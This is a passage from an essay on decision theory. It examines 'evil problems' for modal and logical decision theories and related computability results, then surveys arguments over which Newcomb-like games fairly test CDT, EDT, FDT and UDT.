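A theory we can call the proof-seeker takes the left box if PA proves that it will get the best outcome, and otherwise takes the right box. Its formula is T(u) = □u. By the shortcut, B is □⊥, so the proof-seeker takes the left box if and only if PA proves a contradiction. PA does not prove one, so the proof-seeker takes the right box and gets $1,000, while anyone who takes the left box gets $2,000.

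For a player who takes the left box, the payoff rule reduces to ¬□⊥, so "the left box pays $2,000" is equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove. The proof-seeker therefore cannot find a proof of this in PA. An agent who takes the left box out of habit gets the $2,000 anyway.

Now add the consistency of PA to the axioms in which the proof-seeker searches. In the game built against the original version, the strengthened version can prove that the left box pays more. So it takes the left box exactly when it can prove that it takes the left box. It is now in the same position as FairBot against its copy, and Löb's theorem supplies the proof. It takes the left box and gets $2,000. (Fallenstein proved more generally that suitable true axioms let one kind of logical decision theory get the best outcome in any single provably extensional game.)

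The strengthened proof-seeker has its own evil problem, though. In that game, B is the statement that PA together with the new axiom proves a contradiction. This is false too, so the strengthened proof-seeker takes the right box, and again the left box holds the larger sum. To prove this, the agent would need the consistency of the strengthened system as yet another axiom.

### The general theorem

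With more acts and outcomes, the builder compares lists instead of single letters. She gives the player the best outcome if the player's act differs from T's and the second best if it matches. She uses the version of the fixed-point theorem for several formulas to find the list B. The rival T′ does act 1 unless B does, in which case it does act 2, so it never matches B.

This proves that for every modal decision theory, if there are at least two acts and two outcomes, there is a provably extensional modal decision problem in which that theory receives the second-best outcome and another modal theory receives the best. So no modal theory does as well as possible in every provably extensional game.

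The theorem uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the size of T's loss does not follow from it. The builder can choose how far apart the outcomes are, and if there are more than two, she can make the worst one the result of a match without changing the argument.

The theorem does not cover causal and evidential decision theory as philosophers state them, because they multiply probabilities by payoffs and a modal theory contains no probabilities. Skalse's construction does cover them, but it assumes that the builder can compute which acts these theories permit. The theorem also does not cover an agent who tosses a coin, because a modal theory always selects one act.

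A modal theory is also an idealisation, because its act depends on whether a proof of any length exists, while a real program has to stop searching at some point. Barasz and colleagues defend the same idealisation in their own work by noting that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length. For instance, one can write FairBot as a program that checks every proof up to some maximum length, and it still cooperates with its copy if the maximum is large enough. Such programs can run, but they are often extremely inefficient.

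### Earlier results for players who read each other's programs

Economists had found similar limits by about 1990, when they began to model the players of a game as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even when it receives all the relevant information as input. The result still holds when all the machines optimize in the economic sense, so it does not depend on including foolish opponents. Anderlini traces it to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational.

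A limit of this kind can arise in a matching game, where program M reads its opponent's code and tries to name the same side of a coin. The builder writes an opponent, D, that runs M on D's own code and names the opposite side to the one M names, so any answer M gives is wrong. If M never answers, it has not played correctly either. D runs M whoever its opponent is, so if M answers, D always names the same side, and any player who happens to name that side wins. D plays the same role as the evil problem in Fallenstein's proof, and its choice corresponds to ¬B.

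Because D ignores who is playing, the game against it is extensional, unlike the game against the opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues say their own failed attempts to define a best program echo the results of Anderlini and Canning.

They also describe WaitFairBot, a family of opponents that is not designed to defeat any one agent in particular. Its versions are numbered by K. Like FairBot, each version looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, but proving that WaitFairBot itself cooperates requires stronger axioms as K grows. Barasz and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. Each agent's ability to predict its opponent is limited, and a large enough K exceeds that limit.

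A good reply can exist even if a player has no means of finding it. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, note this for finite automata, which are much simpler than Turing machines. Every strategy that an automaton can carry out has a best response that an automaton can also carry out, but there may be no method an automaton could follow to find that response. Similarly, the winning act in the evil problem is as simple as "take the left box", but no modal theory finds the winning act in every provably extensional game.

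In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, Canning (1992) considered two players who each use an algorithm to choose, where both algorithms are common knowledge. Canning showed that the players can act rationally if the games are restricted to a natural class of solvable games and the opponents to those whose algorithms are themselves rational. Play then ends in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player could gain by changing only her own. Rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain requires its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

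## The view that only acts and predicted acts may affect the payoff

Given Canning's result that no procedure is best on every domain of games, one might still save the payoff test by picking a domain, justifying the choice, and comparing procedures there. Defenders of the logical decision theories pick their domain by limiting what the payoff may depend on. They consider a game fair if it pays an agent only for what she does or what a predictor expects her to do.

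### Which facts about an agent a fair game may use

Yudkowsky drew the distinction in 2010, when he set out timeless decision theory. He was answering causal decision theorists, who complained that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality and that anyone could just as easily invent a predictor who punishes some other theory. He agreed that such a predictor could be invented. In a game like Discrimination, followers of the targeted theory end up poorer without having chosen badly. Newcomb's predictor, however, ignores theories and fills the box for anyone who takes one box, whether after careful calculation or out of habit.

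Yudkowsky turned this into two definitions. A problem is action-determined if its rules depend on nothing about the agent except acts she has already performed. It is decision-determined if its rules may also depend on what she is disposed to choose at any decision she faces during the problem. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because its rules use the player's choice once when the predictor fills the box and again when the player opens it. This holds even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time, provided the predictor is equally reliable about everyone. Nozick's original version is not decision-determined, because a footnote has the predictor leave the box empty for anyone she expects to decide by tossing a coin. Two people can therefore take the same single box and receive different amounts because of how they decided.

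The definitions apply to a game's rules, which a record of who won what is not enough to establish. Yudkowsky imagines a vaccine, B, that makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day. Only a few people have taken B, all of them with the first genotype. Nearly everyone takes vaccine A and is ill for a week. The record makes the length of the illness seem to depend only on the choice of vaccine. Someone with the second genotype who knows all this is foolish to take A, even though she does what sensible people do and fares no worse than they do.

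No agent can do better than a follower of CDT on an action-determined problem, because everything that depends on her choice there is an effect of her act, and CDT counts all such effects. For decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria. The rules of such a problem assign each choice an expected payoff that is the same for every agent. Gloria knows these payoffs and makes the choice with the highest one. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxers expect $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so Gloria takes one box. No agent can do better, since every agent faces the same payoffs. Decision-determined problems include the action-determined ones, and on those Gloria does what CDT recommends, so she does equally well.

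Yudkowsky's best argument for letting predictions affect the payoff is an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in a desert with no money on him, and a driver who reads faces well will take him home only if she expects him to pay her on arrival. In Yudkowsky's version, the trip costs the driver $20 in food and fuel, and the payment is $100. If the man will see no reason to pay once he is safe, she leaves him there. She cares about the $80 profit, not his philosophy, and predicting his conduct is her only way of telling whether she will get it. People who deal with one another make such predictions constantly, so a class of games that excluded them would exclude much of ordinary life. The real case is not purely decision-determined, as Yudkowsky concedes, because some people blush more than others whatever they intend to do.

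### The fair problem and the hope attached to it

Later writers on logical decision theory speak of a fair problem class, in which payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. A policy specifies what an agent would do after each observation she might make. The definition includes policies because a payoff can depend on what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a computer program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she predicts correctly, a victim who would refuse never receives a demand and loses nothing. If there is a 0.0009 probability that she wrongly expects payment, a policy of refusing costs the victim $900 on average, which is still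 less than the $1,000 that a policy of paying costs.

In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. One might argue that it is unfair to penalise agents for the procedure they run because they have no say in it, but Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem on the ground that it is much harder to argue that agents have no say in what they do. They would agree that Carl, their imaginary follower of CDT, had a grievance if the predictor scanned his brain and left the box empty because she found CDT there, but she considers only whether he will take one box.

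But if Carl has no say in which procedure he runs, and the procedure returns "both boxes", it is not obvious how much say he has in the act. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that any physically determined agent is in the same position, including the agents causal decision theorists have in mind, so the puzzle about control doesn't favour either side. Carl could still satisfy Newcomb's predictor, but not the brain scanner, by his acts. To take one box predictably, though, he would have to stop following CDT in Newcomb's problem.

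The phrase "in the dilemma at hand" excludes games that punish conduct somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a game that punishes everyone who takes $100 in a different problem, where taking it is rational. Followers of CDT take the $100 and are punished. This is no evidence against CDT, since the only way to escape the punishment is to choose badly in the other problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory outperforms all others in all settings. They hope there may still be a general-purpose theory that matches or beats every rival in fair dilemmas, if someone can define fairness satisfactorily. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses. The word "intuitively" matters because some dilemmas that are fair by their definition seem unfair to them.

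*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends FDT through a handful of particular cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2017), claims that FDT outperforms all earlier theories in every case the paper considers. This claim covers only those cases, and the full draft of the paper does not define a fair class.

The best of the cases fits the 2017 definition. In it, Death is a perfect predictor who has already made a final prediction of where an agent will be tomorrow, and he will be waiting there.

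| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agent climbs Mount Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Dying on Olympus is worth 500 because it includes a conversation with the gods. Wherever Death is, at least one city is better than the mountain, so a follower of CDT picks a city, meets Death there and gets 0. Fiona, who follows FDT, climbs the mountain and gets 500. Neither payoff depends directly on how the agent reasoned.

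Two remarks in *Cheating Death in Damascus* come close to this restriction. One concerns a predictor who forecasts only from eye colour. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, a blue-eyed follower of FDT does too, because the forecast does not depend on her reasoning. A forecast should affect her choice only if reaching a different conclusion would have changed the forecast.

The other remark is about an agent deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them braver but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10, and holding fire 0. Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −17. But shooting doesn't cause the lesion, and for someone with the ordinary one-in-five chance of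 having it, shooting is worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2. If the details are filled in one way, FDT recommends shooting. Levinstein and Soares accept that agents who shoot may end up worse off on average, and they attribute this to factors that no recommendation could change. Though they don't call it one, their reply is a restriction on the payoff test, and it has the same purpose as Yudkowsky's vaccines.

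### Evil problems meet the definition

Both DP(XDT) and Problem 1 pay every player by the same rule, whatever her theory and whatever she does elsewhere. *Problematic Problems for TDT* makes this claim for Problem 1 and calls it at least as fair as Newcomb's problem. One commenter there thought that it met Yudkowsky's definition of a fair test but still "acts like an unfair test". The evil-problem theorem shows that the trouble is general, because for every modal theory there is a game that pays for acts alone and in which some rival does better. Anyone who holds this view must therefore either narrow the class of fair games or stop expecting the best theory to do at least as well as every rival in all of them.

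Yudkowsky showed that nobody can beat Gloria on a decision-determined problem, but his argument assumes that she knows which payoff goes with which choice. If Gloria is a definite procedure, a builder can write a game that pays more for whichever of two boxes she does not take. Suppose she knows that the left box pays more. She then takes it, which means the right box pays more, so she did not know this after all. The same happens if she starts with the right box. Gloria cannot have the required knowledge in this game, so Yudkowsky's guarantee, though correct, does not protect her here. Requiring accurate beliefs, as the 2017 definition does, does not help either, because Gloria might be right about everything she has an opinion on and have no opinion about which box pays more.

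Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the difficulty in a footnote about the game that punishes anyone who acts as Fiona does. They suggest comparing Fiona's result in this game with Carl's result in the analogous game, which punishes anyone who acts as Carl does, rather than with his result in the same game. Each then faces a game aimed at their own theory. But, as they say, nobody has a principled way to turn a game that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another, or knows whether a counterpart always exists. Swapping the names is not enough, because if Omega simulates CDT instead of TDT in Problem 1, followers of CDT tie for first place.

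### Letting a game refer only to its player

A tidier repair would let a game refer to the agent only through an empty slot, where the player is inserted, and would forbid the game to contain a decision procedure of its own. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* observed that Problem 1, written as code, would have to include the complete source code of some version of TDT. Newcomb's problem doesn't have to include any agent's code, because it runs whichever agent is in the slot. The rule would exclude the game "act differently from Fiona". The closest game it allows is "act differently from how the predictor expects you to act", which every perfectly predictable player loses.

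A builder can often remove the procedure's name from a game and keep the payoffs. In the game built against the proof-seeker, the sentence B turned out to be the claim that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a contradiction. The left box therefore pays $2,000 if PA is consistent, and the right box pays $2,000 if it is not. This rule names no procedure, and a logician who had never heard of the proof-seeker might write it, but the proof-seeker still loses. A ban on named procedures thus excludes one wording of a game and admits another with exactly the same payoffs.

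Problem 1 also shows this weakness. The simulated follower of TDT takes only box B, so Omega could skip the simulation, put $1,000,000 in B and tell the players that both boxes are full. Each act would pay what it paid before. But a follower of TDT who heard this would take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000 like everyone else. She loses $1,000 in the original game because she learns about the boxes through a simulation whose choice she cannot separate from her own. A definition of fairness based only on how payoffs depend on acts has to treat the two versions alike.

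The ban also excludes too much. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The ban allows this game if the program specifies the opponent as a copy of whoever is playing, but forbids it if the program specifies the opponent as Fiona, even when Fiona is the player and her situation is the same in every respect. Other people have decision procedures of their own, and an agent who lived among followers of FDT would meet forbidden games every day.

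*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a later forum post in defence of FDT, restates the fair class and gives a reason for ignoring games outside it. In a fair game, the agent gets to choose, and she knows everything about the situation in advance, including what simulations she might be in. Predictors can simulate her acts perfectly but have no access to her decision theory. Without the conditions on her knowledge and the predictors' access, according to the post, every game has a mirror image. If one predictor pays $1,000,000 for following CDT, another could pay the same for following FDT. Similarly, a character called Omicron pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and another called Omelette pays it to anyone who would take one. Both rely on a simulated agent who wrongly believes she is facing the ordinary problem. If each game has the same weight as its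 mirror image, the two cancel, and only fair games affect the ranking of decision theories.

The whole argument depends on the equal weights, which the conditions don't require. The conditions also don't clearly exclude evil problems, because a predictor who simulates Fiona learns nothing about the theory of the person in front of him, and he can announce the simulation to everybody. Cancelling such a game would require its mirror image, which Yudkowsky and Soares could not supply in general. One commenter raised a different worry, close to Neal's argument about near-perfect predictors: a follower of CDT who might be the simulation will also take one box. CDT and FDT would then agree in many of the games in the class that were supposed to separate them.

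### The best an agent can do and the best anyone can do

Another option is to keep the definition and expect less. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* brought up a variant of the mixed-population game from *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* that shows how. The variant replaces the population with a coin toss. Omega simulates a CDT agent if the coin lands heads and a TDT agent if tails, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes only B.

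The average payoffs depend on what the two theories recommend.

| TDT recommends | CDT recommends | Average for TDT's followers | Average for CDT's followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only B | Both boxes | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Both boxes | Only B | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

CDT recommends taking both boxes and TDT recommends taking only box B. These choices give the averages in the second row. The comment mistakenly gives $500,500 for CDT's followers because it counts the $1,000 in box A only half the time.

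When CDT recommends both boxes, followers of TDT can get at most $500,000, while somebody else gets $501,000. The commenter concluded that in these games the best I can do is not necessarily the best anyone can do, and that this describes them better than calling them unfair. Another commenter widened the gap by imagining Newcomb's problem with a billion-dollar bonus for followers of CDT, whatever they choose. A follower of TDT can't get the billion by any choice she makes, but it would still be foolish of her to leave with $1,000 when she could leave with $1,000,000.

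This suggests a weaker standard, that a good procedure gets its followers the most that *they* could have got. TDT meets that standard in the coin-toss game, but CDT doesn't, because its followers would average $499,000 more if it recommended taking only B, whatever TDT recommends.

I doubt that a causal decision theorist would accept this result. The table's figures for what followers "could have got" come from changing the recommendation both in the player's head and in Omega's simulation. She would change only the player's act, because the simulation is over by the time anyone chooses. By her reckoning, a follower of TDT who takes only B gives up an available $1,000, so TDT's followers fell short of their best. The payoff test was attractive because we could count the money without first settling the disagreement about what depends on a choice, but the weaker hope brings that disagreement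 back.

### When a prediction and an act come apart

If a predictor is always right, its forecast matches every agent's act, so basing the payoff on one or the other makes no difference. A problem arises when the predictor makes mistakes that depend on how the agent reasons.

Two small games illustrate the problem. In the first, the agent gets $2,000 if PA proves that she takes the left box, and $1,000 otherwise. The second game is the same, with "right" in place of "left". An agent who always goes left wins the first game, and one who always goes right wins the second. A short proof shows that no modal theory wins both, though one might expect some theory to go left in the first and right in the second.

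1. Suppose that PA were inconsistent. Everything follows from a contradiction, so PA would prove every statement. A modal theory chooses only by what PA proves about the outcome. It would get the answer "yes, provable" to every question in both games, and so it would take the same box in both.
2. One can carry out this reasoning inside PA. PA therefore proves that if a given theory takes the left box in the first game and the right box in the second, then PA is consistent.
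3. To win both games, the theory's acts must be provable. PA must prove that it goes left in the first and that it goes right in the second.
4. Combining these proofs with step 2 gives a proof in PA that PA is consistent. Gödel showed that no such proof exists unless PA is in fact inconsistent.

The proof-seeker shows how the loss comes about. She takes the left box if PA proves that she will get the best outcome, and otherwise takes the right one. In the first game, Löb's theorem guarantees the proof she needs, as it did for FairBot, so she goes left and gets $2,000. In the second game she finds no proof, so she goes right, which is the winning act. But she gets only $1,000, because to prove that she goes right, PA would first have to prove that her search fails, which it cannot do. An agent who always goes right performs the same act and gets $2,000.

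The result is narrow because a modal theory learns about a game only through what PA proves about its outcomes. A program that read the rules and followed the list "first game, left; second game, right" would win both. Fallenstein showed, however, that suitable axioms let one logical decision theory get the best outcome in any single provably extensional game, and the two games show that this positive result does not carry over once a predictor works by proof. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, met the same obstacle in a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) that chooses by searching for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy that PA proves would lead to the outcome it is considering. They warn that the necessary proofs may not exist if other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do.

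In 2010, Yudkowsky had guarded against such cases by assuming that the predictor is equally reliable whatever algorithm the agent uses. Rewarding a predicted act is then as harmless as rewarding the act itself. But the assumption is strong, because any predictor with limited time, memory or axioms will predict some agents more reliably than others, and two agents who do the same thing may then receive different payoffs.

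### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher's problem Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and knows the predictor's program. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, so he reasons about her in general terms, but she can simulate him. If she does, she learns whether the closed box is full, and taking both boxes then brings her $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. But the predictor can tell without a detailed simulation that an agent of this sort will take both boxes, so he leaves the closed box empty and she gets $1,000. A much simpler agent, who takes only the closed box without calculating anything, gets $1,000,000.

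Soares and Fallenstein describe a related game between a person and an agent who follows UDT and can simulate that person completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The person has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor, and he reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1. He writes 9 and the agent writes 1, so the weaker predictor gets $9 and the stronger one gets $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

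Agent Simulates Predictor is arguably unfair because two agents who make the same choice can receive different payoffs when their algorithms differ. The predictor can follow an agent's reasoning only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough. A powerful agent might decide to take one box after a long calculation that the predictor could not follow, and find the box empty. Another agent takes one box by reflex and finds the million. The problem is also hard to translate into the formal classes for which people have defined fairness exactly, such as games written in provability logic, or programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop.

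On the other side, one can imagine a long series of such problems in which each round provides more computing power than the last, so that both parties can work out what happened in all the earlier rounds. A predictor who learns from those rounds will eventually forecast any steady policy correctly, whatever code produces it. Only the policy then matters, so the series looks fair. I find this persuasive about the series but less so about the single problem. If one agent plays every round, even a follower of CDT may have reason to take one box early on, because doing so makes the predictor more likely to fill the box later, as Yudkowsky pointed out about repeated Newcomb problems in 2010. Repetition may therefore remove the difficulty of the original problem as well as its unfairness.

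The number game is harder to classify than either side allows. Writing 1 is the best reply to 9, so the UDT agent made no mistake once the person had written 9. If the person would have written 5 against an agent who firmly wrote 5 regardless of what the person wrote, then the payoff depended on the agent's policy, the game was fair by the usual definition, and UDT chose a poor policy. If he would have written 9 against anyone, then no policy could have earned more than $1, and the agent did as well as possible. The description of the game doesn't specify which of these is true, so one cannot tell whether a different policy would have earned the agent more. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, sees little point in deciding whether such problems are fair, because a problem that captures something about real bargaining needs a good answer either way.

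## The view that some games reward irrational choice

Most causal decision theorists reject the standard by which Newcomb's problem counts as fair. When one-boxers taunt them with "Why ain'cha rich?", they reply that Newcomb's predictor makes people rich for being disposed to choose badly, as an eccentric donor could. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave this reply in 1978. David Lewis endorsed it in a 1981 article named after the taunt, and James Joyce endorsed it in a 1999 book.

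### Riches that arrive before the choice

Wells explains the reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a game called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the day before the choice an observer looks at the agent's eyes and puts the million in the closed box if she judges that they are blue. A blue-eyed agent who takes only the closed box every month nearly always makes $1,000,000, while a green-eyed agent who takes both nearly always makes $1,000. The blue-eyed agent is rich because of her eye color, even though she leaves $1,000 in the open box each month. The green-eyed agent could hardly have done better with the boxes she was given.

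Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor works by scanning brains. The predictor looks for a neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, and puts the million in the closed box for anyone who has it. People with E are in the same position as people with blue eyes, since the money is already there before they choose. Wells concludes that one-boxers are richer because they more often get a chance at the million, and that their wealth is no sign that they choose well.

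Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, makes the same point by listing what each agent could have had. A one-boxer who got the million chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum. A two-boxer who got $1,000 chose between that and nothing. Schwarz compares this with a dinner at which the host offers known followers of CDT a five-star menu and known followers of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but nobody would take that as evidence for CDT. He agrees that anyone who could change her habits before the prediction should become a one-boxer. Newcomb's problem doesn't offer that option, because the agent decides after the prediction.

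Followers of EDT also need some reply of this kind. *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow's dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, uses an argument from Gibbard and Harper in which both boxes are transparent. Because the agent can see what is in the boxes, her choice gives her no further evidence about their contents, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty. Someone who would leave the $1,000 even when she could see the million usually finds the million there. She ends up richer than followers of either theory, although her choice is irrational according to both. A follower of EDT therefore can't hold that the richer agent always chose better. A follower of FDT can still say that the richer agent chose better in this game, because FDT recommends taking one box here too.

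Logical decision theorists answer that a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem faces a poor menu because she is someone who takes both boxes. The brain scan predicts choices only if E correlates with whatever leads people to take one box, so an agent whose reasoning was going to end in one-boxing would probably have had E. In Bluecomb, by contrast, a green-eyed agent who decides to take one box still has green eyes, and her closed box stays empty.

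A causal theorist can accept all of this except the last step. Whether the agent has E was settled yesterday, and nothing she does today can change that. This is what causal theorists mean when they say the menu is outside the agent's control. The two sides can agree about the scan, the boxes and the final sums, and still disagree about which of these facts to credit to the agent's choice.

Ahmed, who defends EDT, uses Harry Frankfurt's examples about free will to attack the defence of two-boxing that appeals to opportunities. In a typical example, a person does something of her own accord, while a bystander stands ready to make her do it if she shows signs of deciding otherwise. On the usual reading, she could not have done otherwise. Ahmed argues that some of these examples are also Newcomb problems, because the bystander acts on a prediction. If so, no one can consistently accept both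 the usual reading and this defence of two-boxing. A causal theorist may be content to reject the usual reading and say that the person did have an opportunity to do otherwise.

### A game in which opportunities are equal

Wells accepts winnings as evidence of good choice only when the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed, meaning that circumstances outside their causal control did not favour one group. In his example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free gains an average of $1,000, and paying for it loses an average of $2,000. Every agent faces the same odds, so if one keeps paying and ends up poor, her poverty is good evidence that she chooses badly.

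Lewis looked for a game that would turn the taunt against one-boxers and concluded that there was none. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT can be certain that the choice she considers irrational goes with getting rich. This can never happen to a follower of EDT, because EDT would recommend any choice she was certain went with getting rich.

Frank Arntzenius proposed a possible example of a game that rewards irrational choice in 2008. The Yankees win 90% of a long series of baseball games against the Red Sox, and an agent must bet on one team before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. Either way, evidential decision theory (EDT) favours the Red Sox, since she would win $2 rather than $1, or lose $1 rather than $2. An agent who follows EDT therefore always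 bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who always bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents.

Defenders of EDT objected that these averages combine people who had heard different things. In both the group told they will win and the group told they will lose, people who bet on the Red Sox do better than those who bet on the Yankees. Wells accepts the objection but adds that a CDT agent doesn't reliably bet on the Yankees anyway, since if she expects to bet on them and hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Red Sox will win.

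In Wells's own game, Newcomb Coin Toss, the agent loses money before she learns anything. First, a coin toss determines whether the box contains a check or an invoice. A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will pay the $3,000, and sets a light.

| | Predictor expects her to take the box for free | Predictor expects her to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the check | Light on | A second coin decides |
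| Box contains the invoice | A second coin decides | Light off |

The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose she follows EDT and believes the predictor is perfect.

- If the light is on and she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected it, and the box must contain the check. She gains $3,000 for certain. If she takes the box for free, there is one chance in three that it contains the invoice, so this is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667.
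- If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it must contain the invoice, and she loses $4,000. If she pays, there is one chance in three that it contains the check, so this is worth 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000, or about −$3,667.

Under EDT, she should therefore pay $3,000 whatever the light shows. Before she looks, though, she prefers to take the box for free, because her choice is not yet evidence about how the coin landed. She foresees that looking would lead her to pay $3,000, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free. She loses an average of $1,000 per game. A follower of CDT looks at the light and takes the box for free, because paying would make her $3,000 poorer whatever is inside. She gains an average of $1,000. Both agents had the same chance of the check, and Wells concludes that EDT's advice is irrational.

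The follower of EDT can't bind herself in advance to look and then take the box for free, but Wells argues that this doesn't explain why she does worse than the follower of CDT, who can't bind herself either. His case counts only against EDT. A follower of UDT, who chooses a whole policy at the start, would also look and take the box for free, because no forecast can change what the coin put in the box.

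Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his main claim is true. He derives four possible problems from the example and claims that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also claims that in another case, followers of CDT have the same opportunities and end up poorer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, summarises Ahmed's complaint about the fee. When the two agents decide whether to pay it, they have different evidence about what will happen, because one knows that she will follow EDT later and the other knows that she will follow CDT. The comparison is therefore not between agents in the same situation.

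Weatherson points out that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where a follower of CDT expects an empty box and a follower of EDT expects a full one. If that difference makes a comparison unfair, the original argument for one-boxing fails too. This is a good answer if the agents know which theory they follow. But an agent with no idea what she is about to do can still face Newcomb's problem, whereas paying Wells's fee makes sense only if she can foresee her later choice.

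Weatherson offers a different game to avoid the dispute about self-knowledge. The chooser sees how a fair coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon has accurately predicted the chooser's plan for heads and for tails, but has not seen the coin. It hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The chooser's payoffs are as follows.

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
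| Heads, chooser says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, chooser says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, chooser says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, chooser says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends "Up" on heads. On tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", because the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, which pays her 44. But her plan also reveals the coin when it lands heads, where she gets only 40, so she averages 42. The version of CDT that Gallow defends recommends "Up" on tails as well. Saying "Up" on tails is worth 12 more than saying "Down" if the demon expects "Up", and only 4 less if he expects "Down". Because the chooser says "Up" either way, the demon learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random. The four payoffs for "Up" are then equally likely, so she averages 127.

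If the 400 were any positive number below 60, EDT's followers would be richer than CDT's, although neither theory would change its recommendations. The number determines who is richer but doesn't affect the choice on tails, the only one on which the theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that winnings show which theory one would have done best to adopt at the outset. EDT and CDT judge a choice by what may still result from it, so he thinks followers of EDT can't consistently appeal to winnings. He leaves open whether theories such as FDT can.

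A causal theorist can't count this game as a fair win either. On heads, the follower of Gallow's theory gets 400 half the time because the demon predicted an uninformative plan, so by Wells's requirement she had better opportunities.

### Counting the wealth that a choice creates

Gallow's dialogue shows that equal opportunities are hard to define. Suppose there are two doors, one black and one white, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind the door she expects the agent not to open. An agent who always opens the black door averages $20. To give a second agent the same opportunities, we imagine that she faces the same series of rounds but always opens the white door. She averages $80. The comparison therefore counts against opening the black door, and by symmetry it also counts against opening the white one.

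The comparison also requires the predictor to be wrong about the second person 80% of the time. Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty, because the predictor must usually be wrong about one-boxers for them to face the boxes that two-boxers usually face. The one-boxer in the dialogue objects that it is unfair to compare a predictable person with an unpredictable one.

Gallow's two-boxer stops trying to equalise opportunities and asks how much wealth each choice creates. This is what the agent gets minus what the other option would have brought, given the situation she expects to be in when she makes that choice. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000. With the two doors, either choice destroys $60, so both are permissible. The two-boxer compares this to judging an heir's investments by what the heir did with the inheritance, ignoring the inheritance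 itself. She also imagines that the predictor pays the contents of the closed box into the agent's bank account the day before, so the agent only has to decide whether to take the $1,000. The one-boxer admits that this changes nothing relevant, and would still leave the $1,000.

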